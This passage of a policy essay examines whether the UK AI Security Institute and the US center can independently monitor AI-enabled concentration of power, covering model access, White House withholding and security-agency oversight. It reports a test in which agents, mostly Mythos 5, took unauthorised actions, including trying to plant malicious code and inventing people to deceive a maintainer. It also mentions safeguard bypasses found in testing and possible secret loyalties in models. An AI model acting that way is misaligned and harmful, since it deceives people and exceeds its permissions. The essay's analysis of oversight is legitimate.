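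*Trump v. Slaughter* concerns the main alternative, a commission with several members. Congress allows a president to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld that rule in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, in March 2025 without accusing her of any of the three. A district court ordered her reinstatement. In September 2025 the Supreme Court voted six to three to let Trump keep her out of office while it considered the case. At the hearing that December, most of the justices seemed inclined to side with him.

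A law creating an American monitor should therefore not make the monitor's independence depend on a limit on dismissal. In *Collins*, the court declined to make the president's removal power depend on how much authority an agency had. That weakens the argument that a body that only gathers and publishes facts exercises little executive power, so the president has less need to control it, though the argument still has some force.

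Other protections don't depend on who can be fired. Congress can require the monitor to report by a certain date, to send the report to both chambers and the president at the same time, and to list anything it withheld. It can also give the monitor a separate appropriation. A president could still replace the director with someone more compliant, but the new director would have to report under the same headings, so readers could compare a weaker report with the last one. Congress could also place the monitor in the legislative branch, as it has done with its auditors.

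Britain has no equivalent constitutional obstacle. Parliament could give an AI monitor dismissal rules like the OBR's, but a government with a majority could repeal them. The rules would protect the monitor mainly because repealing them would cause delay and public argument.

### Would a statute damage the institutes?

People who value the institutes' present work have two good reasons to be wary of legislation. It could slow hiring, which could ruin institutes that compete with rich companies for a small number of experts. The institutes also rely on developers to share unreleased models voluntarily, and a company that expects a legal demand may give its lawyers more say over what testers see.

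The first worry is realistic, since the House bill caps the number of "critical technical experts" the center may hire. Obernolte proposed removing the cap, then withdrew that amendment too, saying the right number was not yet clear. An office with no founding act has no such cap. But a law can instead grant freedom over pay and recruitment, and some candidates might prefer an employer that a minister could not redirect at short notice.

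The worry about losing companies' cooperation applies much more to giving the institute powers over them than to protecting it from ministers. A law requiring Parliament's consent to dismiss the institute's director would impose no obligations on OpenAI or Anthropic. It might reassure them, since a protected institute would be less likely to hand their secrets to a minister negotiating a contract with one of their rivals. Parliament could pass that protection before debating compulsory access.

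Voluntary cooperation is also less dependable than the objection assumes. In September 2026 the UK institute lost early access to new American models for 17 days because the White House had asked developers to withhold them until US agencies finished their reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take its access for granted.

A more serious drawback of legislation is that a detailed statute can go out of date. A law passed in 2023 that specified exactly which capabilities the institute should test would already miss much of what AI agents do now. The OBR's act avoids this by stating a broad duty and leaving the methods to the office. The same approach could work for a monitor, although a duty to report on whether AI is weakening checks on power would leave more room for dispute than the OBR's duty to report on whether the public finances are sustainable.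 Parliament would probably have to name a few required indicators and let the monitor add others.

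## What can an institute see without developers' consent?

The UK institute and the US center see unreleased models only because companies agree to show them. In September 2026 it emerged that the White House could interrupt this arrangement for the UK institute without a new law. Without a developer's consent, an institute can still test models that are on sale or free to download. It could also examine how its own government uses AI, if ministers or a statute allowed it.

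### How voluntary access works

Leading developers agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 that governments could test their models before release. The agreement was not legally binding, and some companies were slow to honour it. Computer Weekly reported that the Commons science committee was concerned in 2024 by Politico's reports that the UK institute could not get some models in time to test them before release.

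More formal agreements followed, beginning in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US center access to major new models before and after release. The British government signed memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI that July. The memoranda are not legally binding, and they cover public services and economic growth as well as safety. OpenAI's includes a plan to share technical information with the institute. In December 2025 Google DeepMind agreed to share models, data and ideas with the institute for joint research, and to publish some of the results together.

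In September 2025, Anthropic said that government researchers had received models at several stages of development, including versions the public never sees, along with internal security information (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). The researchers also worked with early safeguards and with data from classifiers, the filters meant to catch dangerous requests. They looked for ways around these protections, and Anthropic changed its defences in response. Testers get much more access than paying customers, which helps explain why companies cooperate, because experts attack their defences for free while there is still time to fix the flaws they find.

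The company still decides what to do with the findings. In a House of Lords exchange recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a peer said the institute had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos before launch, including some that could expose instructions for making dangerous substances. Anthropic released the models anyway. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both. Anthropic may have fixed the worst problems first, but the institute could not have required it to.

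Publication depends partly on the developers too. The institute said in February 2024 that it would publish only selected results and leave out proprietary or security-sensitive information. That May, it published results for five models, identified only by colours. It has since named many of the models it tests, but ministers do not provide a full list. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested", citing commercial and security sensitivities. He added that the institute aims to publish results where it can (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

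The total that ministers do give is not very informative. Narayan told Parliament in October 2025 that the institute had tested over 30 models (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), and he gave the same figure six months later (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Readers could not tell from either answer which companies were cooperating or whether one had stopped.

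### The models withheld in September 2026

In early September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the UK institute, the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the decision had caused concern in the institute and elsewhere in government. The Cabinet Office said only that the institute continued to work closely with companies, including Anthropic.

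The timing looked suspicious because the institute had recently embarrassed the company. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that the institute ran 122 cyber tests between 25 and 28 July on agents powered by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the tests, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of those actions. In the worst case, it tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The episode also embarrassed the institute, which had switched on internet access and disabled the companies' cyber safeguards.

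IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) points out that Anthropic did not explain the exclusion or connect it with those findings. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic had paused some external cyber evaluations after the July incident while it tightened its controls. But its launch announcement suggests a reason involving the US government. It said that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that Anthropic was coordinating with the US government to widen access.

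On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from the UK institute until the US government had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, called it the institute's second blow that month. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, says that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day and that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it did not have Anthropic's model.

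Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the White House's stated reason was to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. A senior official told Politico that the developers were "American companies" and that the White House had followed the same policy for each new leading model.

This makes some sense, because whoever first tests a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software can start repairing those flaws first, and a government will naturally want that to be its own agencies. But Britain has the same interest, since its hospitals and ministries run much of the same software. The official's claim about a consistent policy is also hard to reconcile with the case of Mythos 5, which the institute was able to test even though the US government had reviewed it and Anthropic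 had restricted it to selected American organisations. Perhaps American agencies had always tested first and had previously finished in time for the British to test too. If so, the September request turned an informal practice of letting the Americans go first into one that shut the British out.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its request. According to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), Narayan had lobbied behind the scenes for the reversal, and the institute regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

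The widely repeated figure of 17 days measures the time between two newspaper reports. The institute had already missed Mythos 5.1 by 9 September, so the interruption lasted at least a month for Anthropic's models. Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" companies to stop sharing, while Politico and Reuters describe a request. The difference probably mattered little to Anthropic, given what had happened when it turned down the Defense Department earlier that year.

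Since the reversal, American developers may show the institute their models without angering the administration, but they are not obliged to. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) mentions no guarantee for future models and does not say whether American agencies will still go first. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions about the reversal. The institute therefore has its access back, but the terms are not public, and the administration has shown it can withdraw that access.

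### Who decides which organisations get new models?

The September request was part of a wider change. Earlier in 2026 the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, Bloomberg reported. In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was dictating which companies and other organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). Anthropic had previously chosen the users of its Mythos cybersecurity model itself, through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. Both lists of partners now reportedly needed government approval, under a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House said that participation was voluntary.

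A monitor should want to know much more about this, because whoever approves the lists can decide which banks, software firms or defence contractors find the holes in their systems first, and which must wait while others hold a tool that could break into those systems. An official could use that power to reward a political ally or punish a critic. There is no evidence that anyone has done so. The government may simply be keeping a dangerous tool away from careless or hostile users, which is fairly normal for a government. Leaving the choice to Anthropic and OpenAI also gave a lot of power to a few executives, whom voters cannot remove.

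The useful evidence would be quite ordinary, such as which organisations applied for access, who got it and when, who refused the others, and what reasons they gave. A monitor could record this and then check whether politically connected firms waited less time than similar firms without connections. It would also ask a company what happened when it declined one of the White House's voluntary requests.

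But an institute that publishes such a report may lose its own access. If the UK institute wrote that American officials were using model access to favour their friends, those officials could ask developers to withhold the next model from it. They could again give "American companies" as the reason, without mentioning the report. The US center is in a worse position because it belongs to the government that approves the lists, and its director can be gone within days.

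Narayan's lobbying creates a less obvious pressure on the institute from within Britain. He spent some political effort getting the models back, and a British report criticising the White House a few weeks later would have put that access at risk. Even a minister with nothing to hide might ask the institute to delay such a report, and since the institute is part of his government, he could probably force it to.

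### What model access reveals

Testing an unreleased model can produce some evidence about AI-enabled concentration of power. Testers can ask the model to help falsify an election count or draw up a list of journalists to arrest, and record how often it refuses. They can also look for a secret loyalty, though they may well miss it. But this evidence is about the model, not the people who control it. The table compares what a monitor would need with the access that Anthropic described in 2025.

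| Evidence | What a monitor could learn from it | What testers receive | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model and its safeguards | What it refuses to do, and perhaps whether it has a secret loyalty | Models at several stages, non-public versions, classifier data | The developer |
| Early customers | Who gets a head start over everyone else | Not mentioned | The developer, and apparently the White House |
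| Government versions | Whether officials bought looser safeguards | Not mentioned | The developer and the department |
| Usage logs | What executives or officials actually use the model for | Records of the testers' own runs | The developer, or the department for classified systems |
| Contract terms | What a supplier may refuse, and who can override it | Not mentioned | The developer and its customer |
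| Computing capacity | Who could run far more AI workers than anyone else | Not mentioned | Developers and cloud companies |

Some of the missing evidence, such as the Pentagon's use of Claude Gov, is also unavailable to the model's developer, Anthropic, so better relations with the company would not help a monitor obtain it.

Even the evidence in the first row is less complete than it looks, because testers examine the version that a developer gives them and a ministry may run a different one. A cryptographic fingerprint could reveal the difference. It is a short code computed from a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and it changes if anyone alters them. The developer could give the institute the code for the version it tested, and whoever runs the ministry's copy could compute the code for that copy. If the two codes differed, the monitor would know that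 nobody independent had tested the version officials were using. This would not prove wrongdoing, since a department may have good reasons to want a special version.

Losing pre-deployment access hinders a monitor less than a safety tester. Mythos 5.1 shares its underlying model with Claude Fable 5.1, which anyone can buy. Unlike Mythos, Fable blocks sensitive work in cybersecurity and biology. The institute could therefore have tested Fable 5.1 after its launch like any other customer and learned something about, for example, how the model answers political requests. It could not have measured the abilities that Fable blocks, and companies' terms usually forbid customers from attacking a model's safeguards without permission. The public version would often be the right one to test anyway in a study of whether a model flatters the current government.

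Institutes need even less cooperation from developers to test models that people can download. The US center tested DeepSeek's models without depending on DeepSeek's goodwill, and a developer that cannot take its model back has no obvious way to punish a critical report. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that Chinese developers are increasingly releasing such models. But an institute that downloads a model learns nothing about who else is using it, or about any stronger version the developer has kept for itself.

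### Would an institute soften its findings to keep access?

An institute that relies on developers for access has an incentive to soften what it publishes about them. Its reputation, and some of its appeal to the researchers it hires, depends on seeing models before other people do. A company can end that early access without giving a reason, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. Even if the company makes no threats, staff can work out that a harsh paragraph may make the next request harder, and decide that a private email to the developer would fix the problem just as well. That may be true for a security flaw. It works less well for AI-enabled concentration of power, because a private warning that one executive can change a model's training would go to people who may have arranged it that way.

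The known evidence suggests that the UK institute has not gone easy on Anthropic. It published its report on the July incident while it still depended on the company for new models. On 23 October, 12 days after the news that it had regained access, it published a study of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) calls the incident serious and attributes it partly to alignment failures, meaning that the model did not reliably act as intended or respect its limits. If the institute had wanted to please Anthropic, it could have blamed only its own sandbox.

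There is also little sign that Anthropic punished the institute for the July report. The White House's request also covered OpenAI, which fits an American policy better than a grudge within one company. The report may still have made Anthropic more willing to comply with the request.

None of this was a very hard test. The institute could hardly have kept quiet about an accident in which its own agent attacked a stranger's project, and Anthropic had already admitted that failures in the model's behaviour had contributed. Companies also want to know about such failures, since customers will not buy agents that invent identities. It would be harder to publish a finding about the company itself, for instance that its chief executive could give a friendly minister a model without the usual safeguards. No institute is known to have published such a finding, and the agreements described here give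 testers little chance to make one.

Readers would also find it hard to detect softened findings, because they see only the final report. An institute could make this easier by keeping its drafts and letting a parliamentary committee compare them with the published version. Before testing starts, it could also agree with each developer on how long the company has to correct errors and which kinds of information it may ask to remove. The institute would then state in the published report how many removals the company had requested.

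The easiest improvement would be for the institute to regularly publish a list of models, showing which developers had shared them, how long before release, and which had declined. With such a list, the public would have learned about Mythos 5.1 from the institute rather than from unnamed sources in the Financial Times. Companies might object that the list reveals their launch plans, but the institute could publish it a month after each launch. Ministers would have to stop refusing to comment on individual models.

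While the institute had no access, the public also had to rely more on the company's figures. Anthropic's assessment found severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80 percent with Mythos 5. The company warned that the test does not predict real-world behaviour. The improvement may be real, but the institute, whose tests had exposed problems with Mythos 5, could not check it before launch because it had not been given Mythos 5.1.

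### Could a law compel access?

A legal power to demand models would help most when a company does not want to cooperate. Institute staff would also have less reason to worry about offending a developer if they could demand its next model. The European Commission already has a power of this kind, and British MPs want the government to introduce one in the UK.

Foreign developers are the main difficulty for Britain. The committee observes that companies headquartered in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could still make access a condition of selling a model in Britain. OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in London, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters there, so they would find the condition hard to ignore. But a developer could delay its British launch, and the condition would not cover a model that the company used only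 internally in California, which may be the one a monitor most needs to know about.

A British law would be weakest in a case like September's. If the British government demanded a model from an American company and the US government told the company not to share it, the company would almost certainly obey the US government, which can impose export controls and cancel its federal contracts. Britain could fine the company or ban its products, but either would hurt British customers and start a dispute with an ally, and the institute still would not have the model.

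In July, MPs argued that American restrictions on models such as Anthropic's showed the risk of relying on allies for critical technology, and urged the government to set realistic goals for building its own, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’*. A British model might help researchers who had lost access to an American one, but they could not use it to find out what the American model could do or who was using it.

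Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather make the institute less dependent on early access. They suggest that it help British companies that test AI to become trusted suppliers, and do more research on ways to verify and trace what AI agents do. Tracing could show a monitor which official's agent had issued an order or changed a record. Their plan would take the institute beyond its current remit, which they accept would be a decision for ministers. They also warn the institute against taking on too much, and say, for example, that others should lead the adoption of AI in the public sector. That is good advice for a monitor too, since a body that had installed a ministry's software would be a poor judge of it.

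The US government has much less control over evidence about the British state. A British department has a copy of its contract with an AI company, and should be able to find out which version it bought and which decisions it has handed over to software. Parliament could give a monitor the right to see those records, including the department's logs of how officials use the software, without the agreement of OpenAI or the White House. Suppliers may have insisted on confidentiality clauses, but a statute can override them, and the government can refuse to sign such clauses in future. Contracts and logs that belong to the armed forces or the intelligence agencies would be harder to get, because those bodies can classify them.

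## Do ties to security agencies prevent reporting on the state?

Security agencies hold much of the classified evidence a monitor would need, and both the UK institute and the US center already work with them. Those ties could help a monitor get access to secret programmes, but they could also stop it from publishing what it learned or discourage it from looking. Other public bodies examine secret agencies using the agencies' own files. Their experience suggests that a body can work closely with security agencies and still criticise the state, provided it has legal protections that the institutes lack.

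### The partnerships

When Peter Kyle renamed the UK institute in February 2025, the government also listed the security bodies that the institute would work with. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), which does research for the Ministry of Defence, would help it assess the risks of the most advanced models. The institute would build on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, the agency that intercepts communications. It would also work with the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a partnership of government bodies and universities that studies how AI affects national security.

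The institute's criminal misuse team works jointly with the Home Office, including on ways to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children. Researchers could hardly study this without the Home Office, since possessing such images is a crime. But the Home Office is also responsible for the police, immigration and MI5, so a monitor would have many questions for it about the state's own use of AI.

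The US center chairs a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which began in November 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its initial members: the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including its cyber defence agency; and the health department's National Institutes of Health. Members lend the taskforce experts, equipment and other resources. They jointly develop tests, assess risks and try to break models' safeguards, on subjects from nuclear security to conventional military capabilities.

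The taskforce continued after the change of administration, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies. NIST's update doesn't name the agencies that joined, so readers can't tell from it whether the FBI, for example, is one of them.

These agencies can help test models as well as give advice, since evaluators from across government may take part in the center's tests and regularly give feedback through TRAINS (NIST, 2026). Developers often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed, and their agreements with the center allow testing in classified environments. This is a sensible way to find out how much a model could help an attacker.

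### How the ties could obstruct a monitor

The most obvious obstacle is secrecy. Under Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989, most officials who leak information about security or intelligence commit an offence only if the leak does damage. The intelligence agencies' own staff commit an offence by disclosing any such information without authority. A minister can extend this stricter rule, by written notice, to other people whose work is connected with the agencies. Inspectors who examined GCHQ's use of AI would probably receive such a notice, and would then need permission to publish anything they learned there, however harmless.

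In June 2026, a week after an executive order set up classified testing of AI models, news broke that officials had told the US center to stop publishing its reports. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises The Wall Street Journal's story, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. The instruction shows how easily officials can extend secrecy from classified work to an office that had been publishing for months. It doesn't show that the center's partners in TRAINS wanted the reports stopped, since Cairncross works for the White House.

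A monitor might also hesitate to criticise agencies whose help it needs. The center depends on TRAINS members for knowledge of nuclear weapons and cyberattacks that a standards agency would struggle to build alone, and those members could share less of it after a critical report. They could also take over the center's work. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believe the June order gave a new group tasks the center was already doing. In Britain, GCHQ provides some of the institute's expertise and is also one of the agencies whose use of AI a monitor would most want to examine.

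Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, criticised the UK institute's new partnership with Dstl. She took it as a sign that the government was turning its attention to advanced AI in defence and national security. She welcomed the possibility that the institute would investigate the risks, but warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security could give these systems "a clean chit before they are ready". Her main concerns were technical ones, that the models have security holes and that adversaries might be able to extract sensitive data used to train them.

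Khlaaf asked for evaluations insulated from industry partnerships, which applies more directly to the agreement with Anthropic, announced the same day, than to the ties with Dstl. But the argument also applies to monitoring. If the institute had helped the Ministry of Defence assess a system for controlling drones, its staff would find it awkward to report a year later that the system put too many drones under one commander. There is no public evidence that the institute has assessed a military system too leniently, but outsiders would have trouble finding out if it had.

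People who work on security may also start to assume that threats come from outside the government. NIST describes the aims of TRAINS as maintaining American leadership in AI and preventing adversaries from misusing American innovation. Kyle spoke of people who would use AI "against us". The Intelligence and Security Committee is the parliamentary committee that oversees the agencies. Its *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) includes a threat assessment summarising the agencies' views, which describes hostile states and criminals using AI to strengthen their cyberattacks.

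The worry based on documents that state an organisation's purpose is the weakest of the three, because such documents reveal little about what its staff would notice if someone asked them to look for something else. Security agencies also have long experience of looking for traitors among their own employees, which could help them find an engineer who had given a model a secret loyalty to a foreign state. They have less reason to look for a minister who wants a model to be loyal to him, because their job is to serve ministers.

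A body with security clearance can examine the state's own AI if that is its job. Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency is studying how the country's security agencies define, use and oversee AI, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Spy watchdog reviewing Canadian security agencies’ use of artificial intelligence* (2026). Those agencies have used AI to translate documents and detect malware, among other tasks.

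### Why a monitor needs cleared staff

Without staff who have security clearances, a monitor could not examine some of the most worrying uses of AI. Defence and intelligence agencies do not have to list their systems in the American inventory, and even two lawsuits revealed very little about what the Pentagon does with Claude. An independent body without access to classified information could publish freely about surveillance, but its findings might be years out of date.

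Secrecy already limits oversight in Britain's Parliament, where most committees cannot store or routinely handle classified documents. The Intelligence and Security Committee gives the example of the Investment Security Unit, which advises on the security risks of foreign takeovers. The unit moved from the business department to a part of the Cabinet Office that the Intelligence and Security Committee oversees, but the Commons business committee kept the job of scrutinising it. The MPs who scrutinise the unit therefore cannot routinely see much of the material it works with.

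Clearance also helps inspectors ask the right questions. Someone who has seen one agency use a model to rank suspects can recognise the same practice when another agency describes it as a software upgrade. Officials may talk more openly to a person they expect to keep operational details secret. Agencies also have a reason to cooperate, because their powers are easier to justify if the public trusts the overseer. The heads of Britain's intelligence organisations frequently tell the committee that its scrutiny gives them their "licence to operate".

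This is a strong argument for giving a monitor cleared staff, but a weaker one for using the institutes. Their staff would have access to these secrets as partners of the agencies, whereas three existing bodies have access as overseers.

| | Investigatory Powers Commissioner (UK) | Intelligence and Security Committee (UK) | Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it | The prime minister appoints the commissioner and the judges who assist him, normally for three years | The prime minister nominates nine MPs and peers after consulting the opposition leader; Parliament appoints them | The president nominates five members for six-year terms; the Senate confirms them |
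| What it may see | Records of surveillance by about 600 public authorities | Highly classified material from a list of intelligence bodies | Records of federal counterterrorism work, including classified ones |
| Who can cut its reports | The prime minister, after consulting the commissioner's office | The prime minister, after consulting the committee | The agencies that control the secret information |
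| What it has said about AI | A framework for inspecting AI used in surveillance | A summary of the agencies' view of AI as a threat | A staff report on the FBI's online search tools |

### The Investigatory Powers Commissioner

The commissioner is a senior judge who checks how police, intelligence agencies and other public bodies use surveillance powers. He or a fellow judge must approve the most intrusive warrants before they take effect. His office, IPCO, then inspects what the authorities did, and made 393 inspections in 2024. IPCO's inspectors may have to examine an operation that one of its own judges approved, which creates some tension between the two roles.

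In IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), Sir Brian Leveson criticised two departments. He said the Home Office, which funds his office, had outdated systems for managing intercepted material and no coherent plan to replace them. He also revealed that the Foreign Secretary had refused him certain documents in 2023, the first such refusal by any public authority. Leveson challenged the decision and got the documents in September 2024. A general election had changed the government by then, so his legal powers may not be the only reason he got them.

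The report also records that authorities made 106 warrant applications in 2024 to identify a journalist's source. A monitor should publish this kind of figure every year. A sudden rise might have an innocent explanation, but Parliament would at least know to ask for one.

The prime minister decides, in consultation with IPCO, whether to publish the report in full. Leveson submitted it on 24 July 2025, and it became public on 16 December. The public version covered everything, so he did not send the separate secret letter he had sent in earlier years. In a statement that day, the government called the report positive about how authorities had used their powers (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 16th December 2025*, 2025). That was fair, but the published report also covered the refused documents.

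Leveson also warned that further budget cuts could mean fewer or less thorough inspections. The Home Secretary gave his office £15.31 million for 2025/26, about 4 percent less than the year before, although applications for communications data were rising. The law requires ministers to supply him with staff and equipment, but only as much as they consider necessary.

IPCO set out in 2024 which uses of AI it will inspect. Its framework covers AI that helps officials apply for surveillance powers, carry out surveillance, analyse the data or decide what to keep. The framework also covers AI features in ordinary office software, so an agency could not avoid inspection by buying a standard product. IPCO is especially interested in whether AI increases the scale, speed or depth of intrusion into privacy, which is close to what a monitor would want to know about surveillance. Its inspectors now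 use the framework, but the AI chapter of its 2024 report contains no findings. IPCO promises an update in the next report.

A small Technology Advisory Panel helps the judges understand such systems. The computer scientist Dame Muffy Calder chairs the panel, and its members joined inspections in 2024 at MI5, MI6, GCHQ and several police bodies. Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers* asks whether half a dozen experts are a match for the intelligence agencies. They probably wouldn't be on their own, but IPCO's inspectors and judges do most of the work of finding problems.

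The main drawback is that the commissioner's remit is narrow. He can examine an AI system that sorts intercepted messages, but would have no general right to investigate who commands a fleet of autonomous weapons or how dependent a ministry has become on one supplier.

### The Intelligence and Security Committee

The committee oversees more than the commissioner does, including the policies, spending and operations of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. It has also had more trouble with the government. Its staff are civil servants employed by the Cabinet Office, and the committee has overseen two Cabinet Office units since 2013. Ministers promised safeguards against pressure on the staff, but the committee wrote in its 2025 report that these promises "have been completely ignored in recent years".

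The Cabinet Office also controlled the committee's money. Between 2013 and 2024/25, the committee's staff allocation fell from about 15 posts to nine, and its budget fell from £1.84 million to £1.425 million. Over the same period, each of the two Cabinet Office units that the committee oversees more than doubled its staff. The committee reported that staff shortages and problems in how it was governed had at times left it unable to carry out its legal duties. Officials confirmed 15 extra posts in writing in May 2025.

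A government that wanted less scrutiny could achieve it this way without banning any reports. But the committee was able to publish its complaints, including the figures, and other members of Parliament could take them up. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the government would let the committee summon witnesses and punish intelligence officials who misled it. The minister Dan Jarvis replied that the existing law was designed to give the committee the access it needs (Parallel Parliament, *Intelligence and Security Committee*, 2026).

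An intelligence body that wants a passage cut from one of the committee's reports must show how publishing it would do damage. If the committee refuses and the body still expects serious damage, its head must appear in person to argue the case. The prime minister makes the final decision. The committee prints three asterisks wherever it has removed something, so readers can see that the text is incomplete and ask why, but no such marks appeared when the US center's reports stopped.

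Prime ministers don't always make the final decision on what to cut from a published document. The Intelligence and Security Committee (2026) says in a press notice that it ordered a proposed cut to a document in March 2026 because it judged that full publication would harm national security or international relations. A cleared committee of Parliament could likewise settle disputes over what a monitor may publish. The committee would sometimes rule against the monitor, but the government would not be judging its own request.

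Cleared overseers may come to think like the agencies they oversee. The committee has long wanted a tougher Official Secrets Act. It objects that prosecutors must prove damage for certain leaks and that the maximum sentence is only two years. A monitor that relied on officials to report abuses would have reason to oppose a tougher law, though such a law may be reasonable for agents who sell secrets.

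On AI, the committee has mostly passed on the agencies' warnings about other people. Its two open inquiries in March 2026 concerned cloud computing and a loss of data about applicants to ARAP, a government scheme. Its remit is also out of date. A 2013 agreement with the prime minister lists the bodies it oversees, and the committee complains that security work has since spread to departments outside the list. The AI Security Institute isn't on the list, so the committee has no settled right to scrutinise the institute's secret work.

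### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

Congress created the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, on the advice of the 9/11 Commission, to review whether counterterrorism programmes respect privacy and civil liberties. On 21 January 2025, the day after President Trump took office, a White House official emailed two of its members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, asking them to resign within two days. They refused and were dismissed, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). Felten is a computer scientist, so the board lost one of the members best able to judge AI systems.

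The two dismissals and the planned departure of the board's chair left one member, the Republican Beth Williams. According to The Record, the board could not open or close projects without a quorum, though its staff could continue work it had already approved. The board therefore could not start a new inquiry into how federal agencies use AI.

A district judge ruled in May 2025 that the dismissals were unlawful and ordered the government to reinstate the members. In July the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended the order while it considered whether Congress had limited the president's power to remove them. It then put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, according to *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025).

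The Supreme Court ruled for Trump on 29 June 2026, overturning the 1935 precedent that had protected members of the Federal Trade Commission, according to *NCLA Victory! SCOTUS Upends Humphrey’s Executor, Restores President’s Power to Remove Officers* (2026) by the New Civil Liberties Alliance, which had filed a brief supporting that outcome. The ruling makes the board members' case harder, but the appeals court had not decided it by mid-November, when James's *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (2026) urged the judges to protect the board.

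The reduced PCLOB has still done some useful work. In November 2025 its staff published a report on how the FBI uses publicly available information. At the board's request, the FBI released large parts of its internal policies, which the board believes had never been officially public. The FBI refused to release some details of three commercial tools, including Clearview AI, which matches photographs of faces against images collected from the internet. Biometric Update's *How commercial surveillance tools became essential to FBI investigations* describes how the FBI came to rely on all three. The staff could still name the tools and state that information was missing, so Congress and journalists know what to ask about.

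The board ran into trouble over a more political subject in April 2026, when it backed Section 702 in a report. This law lets agencies collect foreigners' communications, including those with Americans, without individual warrants. Senator Ron Wyden dismissed the report because the board's only remaining member had served in Trump's first administration, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The board replied that its professional staff wrote such reports under rules the full board had adopted in 2024. The analysis may well be sound, but outsiders have less reason to trust a conclusion that suits the president after he has removed the members who might have disagreed.

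### Which protections do the institutes have?

The most useful protection is a legal right to inspect. Leveson could insist on seeing the Foreign Secretary's documents because the law requires authorities to give him what he needs for his work. The UK institute has no such right and could only have asked for them. An agency that dislikes a report can also end a voluntary partnership. Any member of TRAINS could stop lending experts to the US center, for example, whereas MI5 cannot end the inspections it is subject to because of a critical report.

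The overseer also needs protection from dismissal. Both Houses of Parliament must agree to remove the Investigatory Powers Commissioner during his term, except on limited grounds such as bankruptcy or a prison sentence. That helps explain why he could write so openly about a minister's refusal. Neither the institute's director nor the center's director has similar protection. The American board had fixed terms, clearances and access to secret files, but these did not protect its members from dismissal.

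Readers need to see when someone has removed material from a report. The committee's asterisks are a simple way to show this, and the institutes could adopt them immediately for their own published evaluations. But no law requires the institutes to mark what they remove, or to publish a report at all.

None of the three overseers has secure funding, so a monitor would need a better arrangement. Parliament could set the monitor's budget for several years at a time and employ its staff directly, which would avoid the committee's problems with the Cabinet Office.

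The institutes' technical skill and working relationships with security agencies would help them understand what they found as monitors. Parliament could add a right to inspect and protection from dismissal. However, the UK institute would then have to investigate GCHQ and the Home Office while asking them for help with its tests. They might become more guarded with its researchers, which could reduce Britain's ability to spot dangerous models, and the monitor would still depend on the agencies it was inspecting.

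## Can model testers measure political power?

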